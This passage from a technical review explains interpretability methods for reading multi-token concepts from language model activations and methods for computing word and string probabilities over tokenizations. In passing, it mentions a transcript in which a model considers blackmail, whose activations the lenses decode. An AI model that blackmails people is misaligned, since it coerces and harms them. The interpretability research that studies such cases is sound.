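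Feucht and colleagues then tested the probes on prompts about named subjects, such as Star Wars, that the models completed correctly (5,063 prompts for Llama-2-7b). At the last token of a subject, the probes' accuracy for both the current and the preceding tokens dropped sharply in the early layers. Accuracy also dropped this way at the last tokens of multi-token words from Wikipedia (80,606 tokens). They call this token erasure, and suggest that the model overwrites information about the individual tokens as it forms a representation of the whole word.

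The controls support this explanation. The first and middle tokens of a subject showed no comparable drop, although they should have if the probes had trouble with names. Single-token subjects, which need no assembly, kept almost all the information about the preceding token. Still, a failed probe shows only that this kind of classifier can no longer find the token. The model may have kept the information in another form, and it must be able to recover the spelling somehow, since it can repeat the word later.

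Feucht and colleagues also used erasure to search for the units a model works with. For a sequence of n tokens, their score is

ψ = (δ_self + Σ ± δ) / (1 + 2n)

Each δ is the drop, from layer 1 to layer 9, in the probability that a probe gives to the correct token. The first term measures how much information the last token loses about itself. The sum covers the two tokens before each position, adding the drop if the earlier token is inside the sequence and subtracting it if the earlier token is outside. For example, "Calgary" is split into Cal+g+ary. When "g" loses information about "Cal", the score for the full word rises, while the score for the fragment g+ary falls because "Cal" is outside it.

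The method worked only partly. From 500 Wikipedia articles, it extracted about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7b, of which 44.9% were multi-token words or names. It found less than 2% of the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama-3-8b, only 5% of about 900 sequences were words or names, and others were phrases like "by per capita income". Llama-3's vocabulary is four times larger, so it may assemble fewer words and more phrases, but there is no list of a model's true units to check this against. The drop is much better evidence for whole-word representations than the extracted vocabulary is.

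### Attention heads that copy whole words

If a model stores a word at its last token, other parts of the model should be able to use it from there. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for concept induction heads, attention heads that would do this to copy a whole word. The induction heads described in earlier work copy one token at a time, by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and promoting the token that followed it.

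The test uses a prompt with random tokens, then a word such as "waxwing" (w+ax+wing), then the same random tokens again and "w". In a corrupted version, other random tokens replace the first half, so there is no "waxwing" to copy. The researchers patch the output of one head from the first prompt into the second, at the token just before "w", and measure the effect on "ax":

concept copying score = average of [P(c₂) with the patch − P(c₂) without it]

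Here c₂ is the word's second token. A head that copies only the next token would promote "w", so a head that makes "ax" more likely one position later probably carries information about more of the word. To find ordinary induction heads, the researchers used random tokens instead of words and measured the effect on the next token.

In four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, the two searches found mostly different heads. Some heads also promoted the second of several random tokens, but the largest such effect was at most a third of the largest effect for words. All these effects are tiny. The best head in Llama-2-7b raised the probability of the second token by an average of 0.0011, about ten times as much as the next-best head. Probability understates small contributions to an unlikely token, so experiments on groups of heads are more informative.

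In one experiment, Feucht and colleagues gave the models a list of ten words followed by a partial second list that either copied the first or gave translations, synonyms or antonyms of its words. They disabled the highest-scoring heads by replacing their outputs with averages. In Llama-2-7b, disabling concept induction heads impaired performance on translations, synonyms and antonyms but not on exact copying. Disabling token induction heads made the model worse at copying random tokens but did not impair translation. With 32 token induction heads disabled, the model paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to repeat. The separation was less clear in Pythia-6.9b. The study scored only the first token of each word, but it excluded word pairs whose first tokens match.

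The concept heads also carry meaning across languages. When the researchers copied the outputs of the top 80 concept heads from a Spanish–Italian translation prompt into a Japanese–Chinese one, Llama-2-7b tended to write the first prompt's word in Chinese. They scored the generated text and accepted synonyms, so this result does not depend on the first token.

Both studies cover only words that appear in the prompt. If the model infers the concept "black hole" without the phrase appearing there, the phrase has no last token where we could look for the concept.

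### The Jacobian lens

To find unspoken concepts, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, first improved the readout of single tokens. The logit lens assumes that a hidden state in a middle layer uses the same directions as the final one. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, instead estimates how a change in the middle layer affects the final layer:

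J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The derivative is a matrix whose entries give the change in each number of the final hidden state at position t′ per small change in each number of the state at layer ℓ and position t. The average covers all positions t, the same or later positions t′, and 1,000 prompts. The readout is then

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

where W_U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the model's usual rescaling step. Setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

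Suppose hidden states have only two numbers, and the unembedding row for " black" is (0, 2). For a middle-layer state of (3, 0), the logit lens gives " black" a logit of 0. But if later layers normally swap the two numbers, J_ℓ does too. The state becomes (0, 3), and " black" gets a logit of 6 before rescaling.

Averaging over many prompts is meant to separate what an activation generally disposes the model to say from how the model uses it in one context. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the resulting vectors affect behaviour by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model named that sport, and replacing the "Soccer" vector with the "Rugby" vector made the model answer "Rugby". But the readouts were mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers.

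The J-lens still has only one vector per token. On a transcript in which a model considers blackmail, the lens's top entries include "black" and "ext", and for an unspoken "photosynthesis" its closest entry is "phot". Across 126 prompts with an unspoken intermediate concept, the J-lens was much less likely to place concepts that take more tokens to write in its top ten, and averaging the scores of their tokens didn't help. The derivative can't easily be extended to multi-token words, because the probability of a second token depends on the model having already written the first.

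### Template Lens and Oracle Lens

Gurnee and colleagues propose two ways around this. Template Lens starts from a list of about 12,700 common words. For each word w, Claude writes short passages that end just before w would naturally follow, without using w anywhere. The researchers run the model on these passages, average the hidden states at the final position to get μ_w, and calculate

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

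Subtracting μ, the average over all passages, removes what the words have in common. Multiplying by the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ gives less weight to directions in which hidden states vary a lot, and the small term λI keeps the inverse stable. The result is one vector per word, however many tokens the word takes.

This vector found "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" as whole words. Its success rate stayed roughly constant for concepts of one to four tokens. When the model had to name the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, replacing the Tchaikovsky vector with the Beethoven vector changed the answer from "Russian" to "German". Replacing the vector for the first token, "tch", with the one for "beeth" did not produce this change.

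Template Lens learns from contexts in which a word comes next, so it captures a correlation, not a measured effect on the output. This may be why it sometimes shows the final answer in early layers and skips the intermediate concept. The researchers also had to filter out a few words that ranked highly on many unrelated texts. Template Lens can find only words on its list.

Oracle Lens removes the need for a list by training two more models. One turns any phrase into a template vector. The other, the oracle, is trained with reinforcement learning to propose phrases whose vectors add up as closely as possible to the activation. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the proposed phrases explained an average of 31% of the variance in the activations, after the same kind of covariance correction. At the sign-off of an email in the blackmail transcript, they included "blackmail him by revealing". Because most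 of the variance remains unexplained, an activation could still represent a phrase that the oracle did not propose.

### Asking the model to describe an activation

Patchscopes and SelfIE, two methods from 2024, also produce free text but require no training. They insert an activation into another prompt and have a language model describe it. The description can be any length, so it can express "black hole" as easily as "black".

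Gong and colleagues object that a plausible description may not reflect the activation. They cite evidence that familiar associations can override what the inserted activation represents. If the activation represented a green banana, the model might still write "yellow" because bananas are usually yellow. A description also doesn't provide a vector for the concept it names, so testing whether the model uses that concept requires deriving one separately.

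### How Concept Lens works

Concept Lens, the method of Gong and colleagues, also has the model generate the candidate phrases, but it compares each one with the activation afterwards. For the black hole prompt, it works as follows:

1. Apply the J-lens to the activation and select tokens from different parts of the ranking, including "black".
2. Give the model the original prompt again, with an instruction to name a concept that it brings to mind, and start the answer with one of these tokens. Likely completions of "black", such as "black hole", become candidates.
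3. Put each candidate into a fixed carrier prompt, which tells the model to remember the concept and then continues "Fact: The capital of France is Paris."
4. Record the hidden states during the sentence about Paris and combine them into a vector for the candidate.
5. Compare this vector with the original activation, and rank all candidates together with the ordinary vocabulary tokens.

The sentence about Paris is the same for every candidate, so differences between its hidden states must come from the candidate. The vector for a concept C is

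v_C = Σ αₜ (hₜ − μₜ)

where hₜ is the hidden state at position t of that sentence, μₜ is its average over other concepts, and the weights αₜ add up to 1. Gong and colleagues chose the weights using 300 single-token words, for which the J-lens already has vectors to compare with. If the activation comes from a different layer, they calculate a vector for that layer with nearly the same effect on the final hidden state. Candidates then rank by the cosine similarity

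cos(norm(J_ℓ v_C), norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The probability of generating a candidate in step 2 does not affect its rank.

To test whether the vector represents the whole word, Gong and colleagues took another 500 single-token words and forced each into two tokens, such as air+port. They derived a vector from the pieces and looked for the closest of the 500 J-lens vectors. The closest vector belonged to the right word in 98.0% to 99.8% of cases, depending on the model. Using the vector of the first piece alone, or the average of both pieces' vectors, matched the right word in at most 66.8% of cases. This is strong evidence that the carrier prompt combines the pieces into a representation of the whole word. But all these words are common enough to have their own token, and the test doesn't involve finding an unspoken concept in an activation.

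A smaller test used 37 pairs of concepts with the same first token, like "black hole" and "black coffee". Concept Lens ranked the right concept higher on both prompts for 19 to 26 of the pairs, depending on the model. Random choice would get both right for about 9 pairs.

### Why finding candidates is the bottleneck

For the main test, GPT-5.5 wrote 2,400 prompts that each describe a concept of two to four tokens without naming it and ask for one of its properties. Gong and colleagues tested five open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They used Concept Lens with the J-lens and with R-lens, a later variant that works better in early layers. They also rebuilt Template Lens with a list of 38,400 concepts. A prompt counts as a success if the right concept is in the top ten at any layer in a wide middle range fixed in advance. The table gives averages over the five models.

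| Method | Right concept among the candidates | Right concept in the top ten | In the top ten if supplied as a candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens with J-lens | 43.5% | 36.6% | 89.0% |
| Concept Lens with R-lens | 61.7% | 54.5% | 89.9% |
| Template Lens | 25.7% | 21.7% | 74.0% |

Allowing success at any layer gives each method many chances, but random rankings succeeded in fewer than 0.1% of cases.

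A concept that is not among the candidates can't reach the top ten, however good the scoring is. When Gong and colleagues added the right concept to the candidates, Concept Lens placed it in the top ten for 80.2% to 98.8% of prompts, depending on the model and lens. The J-lens and R-lens versions then scored almost equally. In the full test they were 18 percentage points apart, which matches the gap in how often they found the right candidate. Template Lens is also limited mainly by its candidate list, which contains only about a quarter of the concepts. When the right concept was added, it reached 80.8% on the largest model, nearly as high as Concept Lens.

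Finding the first token is usually the hard part. When given the original prompt and the correct first token, the models completed the right concept in 89.9% of cases. If the lens doesn't rank "black" high enough for the search to select it, "black hole" is unlikely to become a candidate.

However, the model sees the original prompt while it generates candidates, so it can solve the riddle from the text. Without clues, it proposed the right concept for an average of 54.1% of prompts. R-lens clues raised this rate in four of the five models but lowered it from 61.7% to 43.0% in Qwen3.6-27B. J-lens clues lowered it in four of the five. A correct candidate is therefore no evidence that the concept was in the activation, and only the scoring step can provide such evidence.

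Gong and colleagues tested the scoring by keeping the candidates fixed and swapping the activations of paired prompts. The correct concept ranked in the top ten in 61% to 88% of cases with the prompt's own activation, and in 1% to 11% with the other prompt's. The score clearly depends on the activation, but it might still respond partly to words in the description, such as "gravity", rather than to a concept the model has inferred.

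The model also may not represent the intended concept at all. It may have learned to go directly from a description of trapped light to "event horizon", in which case the lens would be right not to show "black hole". When Gong and colleagues rephrased some of the prompts as questions or instructions, Qwen3-14B's success rate with the J-lens was at most 4.2%, compared with 31.5% in the main test. They suggest the model may not consistently form the intermediate concept under these prompts.

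### Replacing one concept with another

Interventions can show whether the model uses a concept that a lens finds. Each prompt in the benchmark is paired with one about the same property of a different concept. Gong and colleagues removed the first concept's vector from the activation, added the second concept's vector, and left the prompt unchanged. If the model uses these representations, its answer should move towards the answer to the paired prompt. The ranges cover the five models and, for Concept Lens, both underlying lenses.

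| Intervention | Partner's answer enters the top ten | Partner's answer in the top ten and original answer outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens, full replacement | 27.6–60.9% | 15.7–59.4% |
| Concept Lens, only adding the partner | 20.1–58.3% | 6.8–54.9% |
| Concept Lens, only removing the original | 3.7–5.4% | 0.9–1.7% |
| Template Lens, full replacement | 6.7–27.9% | 1.4–9.8% |
| Adding a random direction | 1.7–4.8% | 0.8–1.6% |

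The random directions rule out the explanation that any disturbance of this size would produce the partner's answer. The vectors evidently mean, at least in part, what their labels suggest. But the full effect occurred in fewer than half the trials in four of the five models, and an answer in the top ten isn't necessarily the one the model would write.

Adding a vector also shows only that the model can use the new concept. Removing the original concept is a better test of whether the model was using it. After removal, the original answer stayed in the top ten in only 30% to 43% of trials, which suggests that the concept mattered. But the random control only adds a direction, so it doesn't show how much damage removing an arbitrary direction would do.

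### What other groups have checked

The Concept Lens results, including the recovery of split words and the concept swaps, appear to come only from the team that developed it. The 31% figure for Oracle Lens also appears to come only from its developers, who measured it on a single Claude model. A public version of Oracle Lens exists for Qwen3.6-27B, but Gong and colleagues compared their method with it at only one layer.

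The J-lens has more support than Template Lens, since it also produced useful first-token clues in the five open models. The two groups' findings on Template Lens are hard to reconcile. Gurnee and colleagues found that its swaps worked about as well for long words as for short ones, while the rebuilt version rarely produced a complete swap. The models, prompts and scoring rules differ, and the rebuilt version came from researchers with a competing method, so it is unclear whether Template Lens transfers poorly to other models or the second implementation was weaker. An independent comparison would need only modest compute. Gong and colleagues estimate that repeating all their experiments takes about 500 hours on one A100 GPU, and adapting Concept Lens to a model that already has a J-lens takes a small fraction of that.

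## The probability of a string or a word

When Gong and colleagues forced words to be split into pieces such as air+port, models combined the pieces into a representation of the whole word. A model's output, however, assigns separate probabilities to air+port and the single token "airport". The chain rule gives the probability of one tokenization at a time, so finding the probability of the word as text requires summing over all its tokenizations.

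### Three probabilities for one string

For a string x, this sum covers every token sequence v that spells x:

P(x) = Σ P(v), for all v that spell x

Summing the probabilities of all the token sequences that spell a string is called marginalization over tokenizations. For example, if a vocabulary has three tokens, a, b and ab, plus an end-of-text token, the string "ab" can be tokenized as [ab] or [a, b]. Suppose a model gives ab a probability of 0.50 and a a probability of 0.30 as the first token, and gives b a probability of 0.20 after a.

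| Tokens | Probability of the tokens | Probability that the text then ends | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| [ab] | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| [a, b] | 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Sum | 0.56 | | 0.23 |

The sum of 0.56 is the prefix probability of "ab", the probability that a text begins with "ab". The sum of 0.23 is the probability that the complete text is "ab". A researcher who wants to know how often a model starts its reply with a given answer needs the prefix probability.

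A prefix probability can include tokens that extend beyond the string. If the vocabulary also contained ba, the sequence [a, ba] would count towards the prefix "ab", because "aba" begins with "ab". The prefix probability of " flow" includes the token " flower". Unlike the starting-token sum, it weights a short first piece such as " f" by the probability that the model goes on to complete " flow".

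A word is a third case, because the word "flow" has to end after the w but the text can continue. The word's probability therefore lies between the probability of " flow" as a complete text and its probability as a prefix.

### Where a word ends

The leading space in the token " flow" shows that a new word has started, but only the next token shows whether the word has ended. The word is "flow" if the next token is " of", but "flower" if it is "er".

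A tokenizer might split "flower" into flow+er. After a prompt that ends in "She painted a bright", a model might give " flow" a probability of 0.04, and after " flow" it might give 0.5 to "er" and 0.5 to tokens that start a new word. Multiplying the token probabilities gives 0.04 for "flow" and 0.02 for "flower". Adding these counts the texts with "flower" twice, because the 0.04 already includes them. The sum is 0.06, but only 4% of the model's continuations begin with " flow".

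Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Poses a Confound*, prove that the probabilities of all words can add up to more than 1. In their proof, the first token has a probability of 1, and so does a second token that continues the same word. The short word (the first token alone) and the long word (both tokens) then each have a probability of 1, for a total of 2.

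GPT-2 splits "matron" into mat+ron, so it gives "mat" at least as high a probability as "matron", just as "New York" is at least as probable as "New York City". This holds even after "I was a", where "matron" is the more likely word. The probability of the next token then partly reflects how unlikely the word "mat" is. In "I was a mat in France", the token " in" has a low probability because "ron" is much more likely to follow "mat".

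To correct this, let c be the tokens of the context, w the tokens of the word, and B the set of tokens that can start a new word, including the token that ends the text. We want the probability that w comes next and then ends, given that the last word of the context has ended:

P(word | context) = [P(c) × P(w | c) × P(B | c, w)] / [P(c) × P(B | c)]

P(c) cancels, which leaves

P(word | context) = P(w | c) × P(B | c, w) / P(B | c)

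Here P(B | c) is the total probability of all the tokens in B at that position. In the example, suppose it is 0.8 after "bright" and 0.9 after "flower". It is less than 1 after "bright" because the model might extend the word to "brighter".

| Word | Product of token probabilities | Probability that the word ends | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| flow | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.04 × 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.025 |
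| flower | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.02 × 0.9 / 0.8 = 0.0225 |

Before the correction, "flow" appeared twice as probable as "flower". Afterwards the two are nearly equal.

Oh and Schuler derive this ratio by moving the probability of each space from the word after it to the word before it. Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, derive it independently by dividing one prefix probability by another. They also cover special cases. The first word of a text often has no leading space, so that word's denominator has to include tokens without one. Tokenizers that mark the end of a word, as the original scheme by Sennrich and colleagues did, normally need no correction, because the last token of a word already marks where the word ends. Some of these tokenizers omit the marker before punctuation, and those cases need a different adjustment.

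The set B depends on what counts as a word. If only spaces separate words, the comma in "flow," is part of the word. If punctuation also ends a word, B must include the comma, and perhaps the "'s" in "word's".

When a researcher compares two answers to the same prompt, the denominator P(B | c) is the same for both and cancels. The researcher still needs the probability that each answer ends. That probability comes from the distribution after the answer, so the researcher has to append each answer to the prompt, even if it is a single token.

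### How much the correction changes results

Psycholinguists use a word's surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability, to predict how long people take to read it. Pimentel and Meister repeated such an analysis for GPT-2 and Pythia models on four datasets of English reading times, measuring how much surprisal improved the predictions with and without the correction. For the smallest GPT-2 model, the correction raised the improvement from 3.47 to 3.63 on one dataset and from 1.06 to 1.07 on another. The gains were significant for only a few models, but they were consistent enough to be significant on every dataset when all models were combined.

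With the correction, surprisal from larger models still predicted reading times less well than surprisal from smaller ones. In a second analysis, the correction weakened the link between surprisal and word length, and word frequency remained the better predictor of length.

The effect can be larger in sentences where the end of a word is unexpected. Oh and Schuler used sentences such as "After the doctor left the room turned very dark", where readers tend to take "the room" as what the doctor left and have to revise this at "turned". GPT-2 assigns a high probability to a comma after "room". Without the correction, the surprisal from the missing comma counts towards "turned", although it concerns how "room" ends.

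They estimated how much the ambiguity should slow readers down compared with a version that has a comma after "left". The correction lowered this estimate for the two words after "turned", significantly for every GPT-2 model at the first word and for all but one at the second. The estimate did not fall at "turned" itself, because the higher surprisal of "room" carried over into the prediction for the next word.

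The correction is therefore a refinement for ordinary text, but it matters more for experiments built around word boundaries or punctuation. Oh and Schuler note that interpretability researchers often compare the probabilities of critical words in grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and some of these comparisons could be affected in the same way.

### Why the full sum is hard

The word-boundary formula still uses only one tokenization of each word. Pimentel and Meister assume that the model gives all other tokenizations a probability of zero, and note that for a real model, the probabilities of all the tokenizations have to be added up.

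The number of tokenizations grows exponentially with the length of the text. With the vocabulary a, b and ab, each "ab" can be one token or two, so ten repetitions of "ab" have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 tokenizations. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calculates that its own abstract has more than 10²⁶⁷ tokenizations with Llama-2's vocabulary.

The sum is hard because a language model's probability for a token depends on all the tokens before it, including how they split the text. The model can therefore assign different probabilities to what follows two token sequences that cover the same text, so an algorithm can't treat the sequences as one. The number of splits alone would not make the sum hard. The Unigram tokenizer also has to consider every way to split a text, but it can do so efficiently because each piece has a fixed probability.

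Geh and colleagues prove that the sum is #P-hard, which means that it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a large class of logical puzzles. Their proof turns such a puzzle into a tokenization problem:

1. The string repeats "abc" once for each variable in the puzzle, followed by one "d" for each condition.
2. The vocabulary allows every "abc" to split into a+bc or ab+c. The first split stands for "true" and the second for "false".
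3. The model gives each "d" a high probability only if the earlier splits satisfy the corresponding condition.

The total probability of the string then depends on how many combinations of true and false satisfy all the conditions. No one knows an efficient way to count these in general. A similar argument shows that even finding the most probable tokenization is hard.

This result concerns the worst case, a model built to make the sum difficult to compute. It also matters little for short answers. The word "Tokens" has 52 tokenizations in Llama-2's vocabulary, and a researcher can score all of them.

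### Estimating the sum from samples

For longer strings, researchers use importance sampling. They draw N tokenizations from a distribution Q that is easy to sample from, divide the model's probability for each by the probability of drawing it, and average the results:

P(x) ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ P(vᵢ) / Q(vᵢ | x)

The division corrects for Q drawing some tokenizations more often than others. Geh and colleagues sample each token from the language model, but only among tokens that match the next part of the string. In the small example, estimating the prefix probability of "ab" starts with a choice between ab (0.50) and a (0.30). After rescaling, Q draws [ab] with probability 0.625 and [a, b] with probability 0.375.

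| Sample | Model's probability | Probability of drawing it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| [ab] | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.80 |
| [a, b] | 0.06 | 0.375 | 0.16 |

The average ratio over many samples is 0.625 × 0.80 + 0.375 × 0.16 = 0.56, which is correct, but a single sample gives either 0.80 or 0.16. Q samples [a, b] too often because its probability of sampling a does not reflect that b is unlikely to follow. If Q matched the model's true distribution over the two tokenizations, both ratios would be 0.56 and one sample would be enough.

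*You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations* (Cao and Rimell, 2021) samples tokenizations using the piece probabilities of a Unigram tokenizer. BPE has no such probabilities, so *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method that works with any tokenizer. The method divides the text into blocks that roughly correspond to words. For each block in turn, the language model scores up to 128 tokenizations, and one is drawn with probability proportional to its score.

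### How much the canonical tokenization leaves out

Cao and Rimell trained models on English and German news and compared the perplexity of the canonical tokenization with an estimate based on 128 tokenizations. On English news outside the training set, perplexity fell by 0.3%, from 22.62 to 22.56. The difference was larger on text unlike the training data, at up to 1.9% for scientific abstracts and 0.9% for German web pages. For the abstracts, only about five of the 128 tokenizations contributed much to the sum.

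They also found that their models were bad at recognizing a repeated word in a different tokenization. On the English news test set, the average loss (negative log probability) of a word was 4.19 at its first occurrence and 2.59 when it occurred again with the same tokens. When it occurred again with different tokens, the loss was 16.69. Some of the higher loss is probably due to the second tokenization being unusual in itself. Still, the result suggests that a model that copies an answer from the prompt will strongly favour the same tokens.

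Chirkova and colleagues tested GPT-2 and BLOOM on several languages, tweets, speeches and code. They report that the gap in log-likelihood is at most 0.5% in most cases, but only about half of their 16 model-dataset combinations are within that limit.

| Model and text | Gap in log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| BLOOM, French | 0.10% |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia | 0.45% |
| BLOOM, C++ code | 0.98% |
| BLOOM, Basque | 1.31% |
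| GPT-2, tweets | 1.56% |
| GPT-2, transcribed speeches | 1.99% |

The probability of the canonical tokenization is a good approximation for a typical word but not for a whole page. For GPT-2 on Wikipedia, the canonical log-probability is 0.005 bits per character lower than the log of the summed probability of all tokenizations. For a six-character word, this amounts to 0.03 bits, so the sum is only about 2% larger than the canonical probability. Over a page of 3,500 characters, the gap grows to 17.5 bits, and the sum is about 185,000 times larger.

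The average also hides large differences between words. In GPT-2's Wikipedia text, the canonical tokenization had an estimated share above 99.9% in 90% of the blocks, but below 50% in 0.7% of them, such as "temnospondyls", "brevirostrine" and "semiaquatic". Chirkova and colleagues suggest that long, complex words at least partly explain the larger gaps.

Geh and colleagues found extreme cases, such as the invented word "Hypnopaturist". Its canonical tokenization in Gemma's vocabulary, Hyp+nop+atu+rist, has only about 0.0004 of the string's probability, while Hyp+no+patu+rist has 0.9948. Scoring only the canonical sequence would underestimate the word's probability by a factor of about 2,500. The error in log probability is 7.8, which is larger than the average gap between right and wrong answers in Zhang and Nanda's landmark prompts.

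Real words and code can be affected too. For " tongueless", the canonical tokenization tong+uel+ess has 0.474 of the string's probability, while tongue+less has 0.518. In a poster, Geh and colleagues report that the most probable tokenization of the code identifier HEADER_DELIMITER has a share of only 0.412.

These examples are consistent with the small averages, because Geh and colleagues found that the canonical probability was usually very close to the estimated sum. They apparently found the exceptions in text that the models had generated without a prompt, and a model tends to generate tokenizations to which it assigns high probability. Most of the non-canonical sequences in this text were in code or in languages other than English. For the ordinary word "Tokens", the canonical tokenization had a share of 0.996.

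Geh and colleagues also report that non-canonical tokenizations can improve accuracy on multiple-choice questions. When they scored answers with a limited number of sampled tokenizations, Llama-2-7B's accuracy on one benchmark rose from 30.8% to 33.1%. This only weakly supports calculating the exact sum, because they tuned the number of samples on separate validation questions and expected accuracy to return to the canonical result as the estimate approached the exact sum. The benefit seems to come from giving non-canonical tokenizations more weight than the model does. Some gains were also well below one percentage point on samples of about 1,000 questions, and accuracy on one benchmark fell for the small model Mamba.

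### Probabilities for characters and bytes

Prefix probabilities make it possible to calculate the probability of the next character, even though the model predicts tokens:

P(next character is y | x) = prefix probability of xy / prefix probability of x

In the small example, a text can begin with the character "a" through the token a (0.30) or the token ab (0.50), so the prefix probability of "a" is 0.80. The prefix probability of "ab" is 0.56, so "b" follows "a" with probability 0.56/0.80 = 0.70. But when the prompt is the token a, the next-token probability of b is only 0.20.

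Phan, Havasi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Tokenization Bias in Language Models*, show that more training doesn't solve this. If the tokenizer always turns "ab" into one token, then b never follows the token a in the training data, and a perfectly trained model would give b a probability of 0 there, not 0.20. The model can infer from the token a, but not from the character "a" alone, that the next character isn't "b".

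Phan and colleagues' correction goes back to the last token that can't be part of a longer token. Up to that point, nothing that follows can change how the tokenizer splits the text. From there, the method adds up the probabilities of all continuations that match the remaining characters, following the tokenizer's rules. They tested it by training a small GPT-2-style model on random sequences of the letters A and B, where each letter depended on the previous three. The uncorrected estimates were badly wrong, and some were zero for letters that could occur. The corrected estimates closely matched the probabilities used to generate the data.

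Phan and colleagues count only canonical tokenizations. They object to the approach of Cao and Rimell and of Chirkova and colleagues because models are never trained on non-canonical sequences and may behave unpredictably when given them. This is a good reason to distrust a model's predictions after an unusual split, but it isn't a reason to reject the sum as a measure of how often a model generates a string. Chatzi and colleagues observed that models do generate non-canonical sequences, and the resulting text looks the same to readers.

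*From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) includes all tokenizations when calculating a string's probability. It defines the string's covering as the set of token sequences whose text begins with the whole string, but would not without the last token. That token may extend beyond the string. Adding the probabilities of these sequences gives the exact prefix probability, which is the probability that the model's text begins with the string.

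The covering can be very large. For "Hello, worl", it contains 36,608 sequences with GPT-2's vocabulary, but the sequence for "Hello, world" accounts for about 98% of the probability. Vieira and colleagues therefore build the covering one character at a time and keep only the most probable groups of sequences. They tested this on four models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using bytes instead of characters. Keeping more than about eight groups improved the results only slightly. They compared the results with those from 128 groups, so the test does not measure the distance from the exact answer.

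In the same experiment, adding up the probabilities of the text's tokenizations gave a significantly higher probability than the canonical tokenization alone. The test used only the first 4,000 bytes of a Wikipedia collection, so it does not show how much the gap varies between kinds of text.

A method that works with characters can also handle word boundaries. To get the probability of the word "flow", a researcher can add the probabilities of " flow" followed by a space, a full stop or any other character that ends a word. The sum includes all tokenizations, unlike the correction by Oh and Schuler.

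### Prompts that end inside a token

The same calculation solves the prompt boundary problem. After "In the kingdom of the blind, the", GPT-2 gives " one" a probability of 0.98, as in the proverb about the one-eyed man. If the prompt ends with an extra space, the probability of "one" falls to 5 × 10⁻⁷, and the most probable continuation begins with "ills".

A common workaround, token healing, deletes the last token of the prompt and requires the next token to begin with the deleted text. In the proverb, it deletes the space, and the model outputs " one" again. But GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Hello, worl" into "Hello", a comma, " wor" and "l". Token healing deletes only the "l", and the model's most probable token after " wor" that begins with "l" is "l" itself, so the result is "Hello, worlwide".

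Vieira and colleagues instead choose a sequence from the covering in proportion to its probability, then let the model continue normally. For "Hello, worl", this nearly always selects the sequence that ends in " world".

This remedy is less convenient for studying a model's internals than for generating text. The sequences in a covering can have different lengths and end in different tokens, so there is no single position where the prompt ends and the answer begins. Activation patching would have to treat each sequence as a separate prompt. Rewriting the prompt to end at a token boundary is usually easier.

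### Models that use only canonical sequences

Another way to avoid the sum is to stop a model from producing any tokenization except the canonical one. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) proposes two ways to do this. One rules out non-canonical sequences at inference, without further training. The other builds the restriction into the model and requires training. The paper reports that the restriction increased the probability that several models assigned to held-out text.

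In the small example, the token b could no longer follow the token a. The string "ab" could then be produced only as [ab], so its canonical probability would equal its exact probability.

The restriction solves only part of the problem. The token " flow" could still be the whole word "flow" or the start of "flower". Prompts that end inside a token would become a bigger problem, because the model could never write b after the token a. The restriction also changes the model's behaviour. If it simply removed the non-canonical versions of "Hypnopaturist", Gemma would almost never write the word, because nearly all of the word's probability is on one of those versions. A researcher who wants to explain an existing model should therefore measure it without the restriction, unless people also use it with the restriction.

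### When an interpretability study needs the sum

Most studies with common English answers can use the canonical tokenization. The probability this leaves out is usually small, and if two runs leave out the same fraction, it cancels in a difference of log probabilities. The exceptions depend on the answer, the prompt and the comparison.

| Situation | What to calculate |
|---|---|
| A common word after a prompt that ends at a token boundary | The canonical sequence |
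| One answer is the beginning of another, such as "mat" and "matron" | The canonical sequence, with the probability that the word ends |
| A rare name, an invented word or a code identifier | The sum over all tokenizations of the answer |
| A prompt that has to end inside a word | The prefix probability from a covering |
| Models with different tokenizers | Probabilities of characters or bytes |

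For a short answer, a researcher can easily list all the tokenizations, score them in one batch and calculate the canonical one's share of the total probability. If there are too many to list, adding up the probabilities of the most probable ones gives a lower bound on the total, which is enough to show that the canonical sequence leaves out some of the answer's probability.

This check should cover runs with an intervention as well as normal runs. If a patch moved probability from the canonical tokenization to another one, the canonical probability would fall even though the model wrote the same text just as often, much as the probability of " Paris" fell when only its space disappeared. There is little evidence on how often interventions do this, because the studies of marginalization measured models without interventions.

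As with spelling variants, the sum over tokenizations is harder to explain than to measure, because different tokenizations split the answer at different positions. Their probabilities therefore depend on hidden states that don't correspond one to one.

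## Different wordings of the same answer

All the tokenizations of "airport" produce the same text, so a program can find them by checking the spelling. That doesn't work for "computer" and "PC", which can both be correct answers to the question of what someone uses to write emails. Adding their probabilities is simple once a researcher has decided that both count, but it is hard to know which strings belong in the sum and whether leaving some out matters.

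### The case for surface form competition

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, argue that ignoring other wordings makes language models look worse at multiple-choice questions than they are. In their example, a human wants to submerge himself in water and has to choose between "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". The argument goes like this:

1. A model divides a total probability of 1 among all possible strings, not just the four options.
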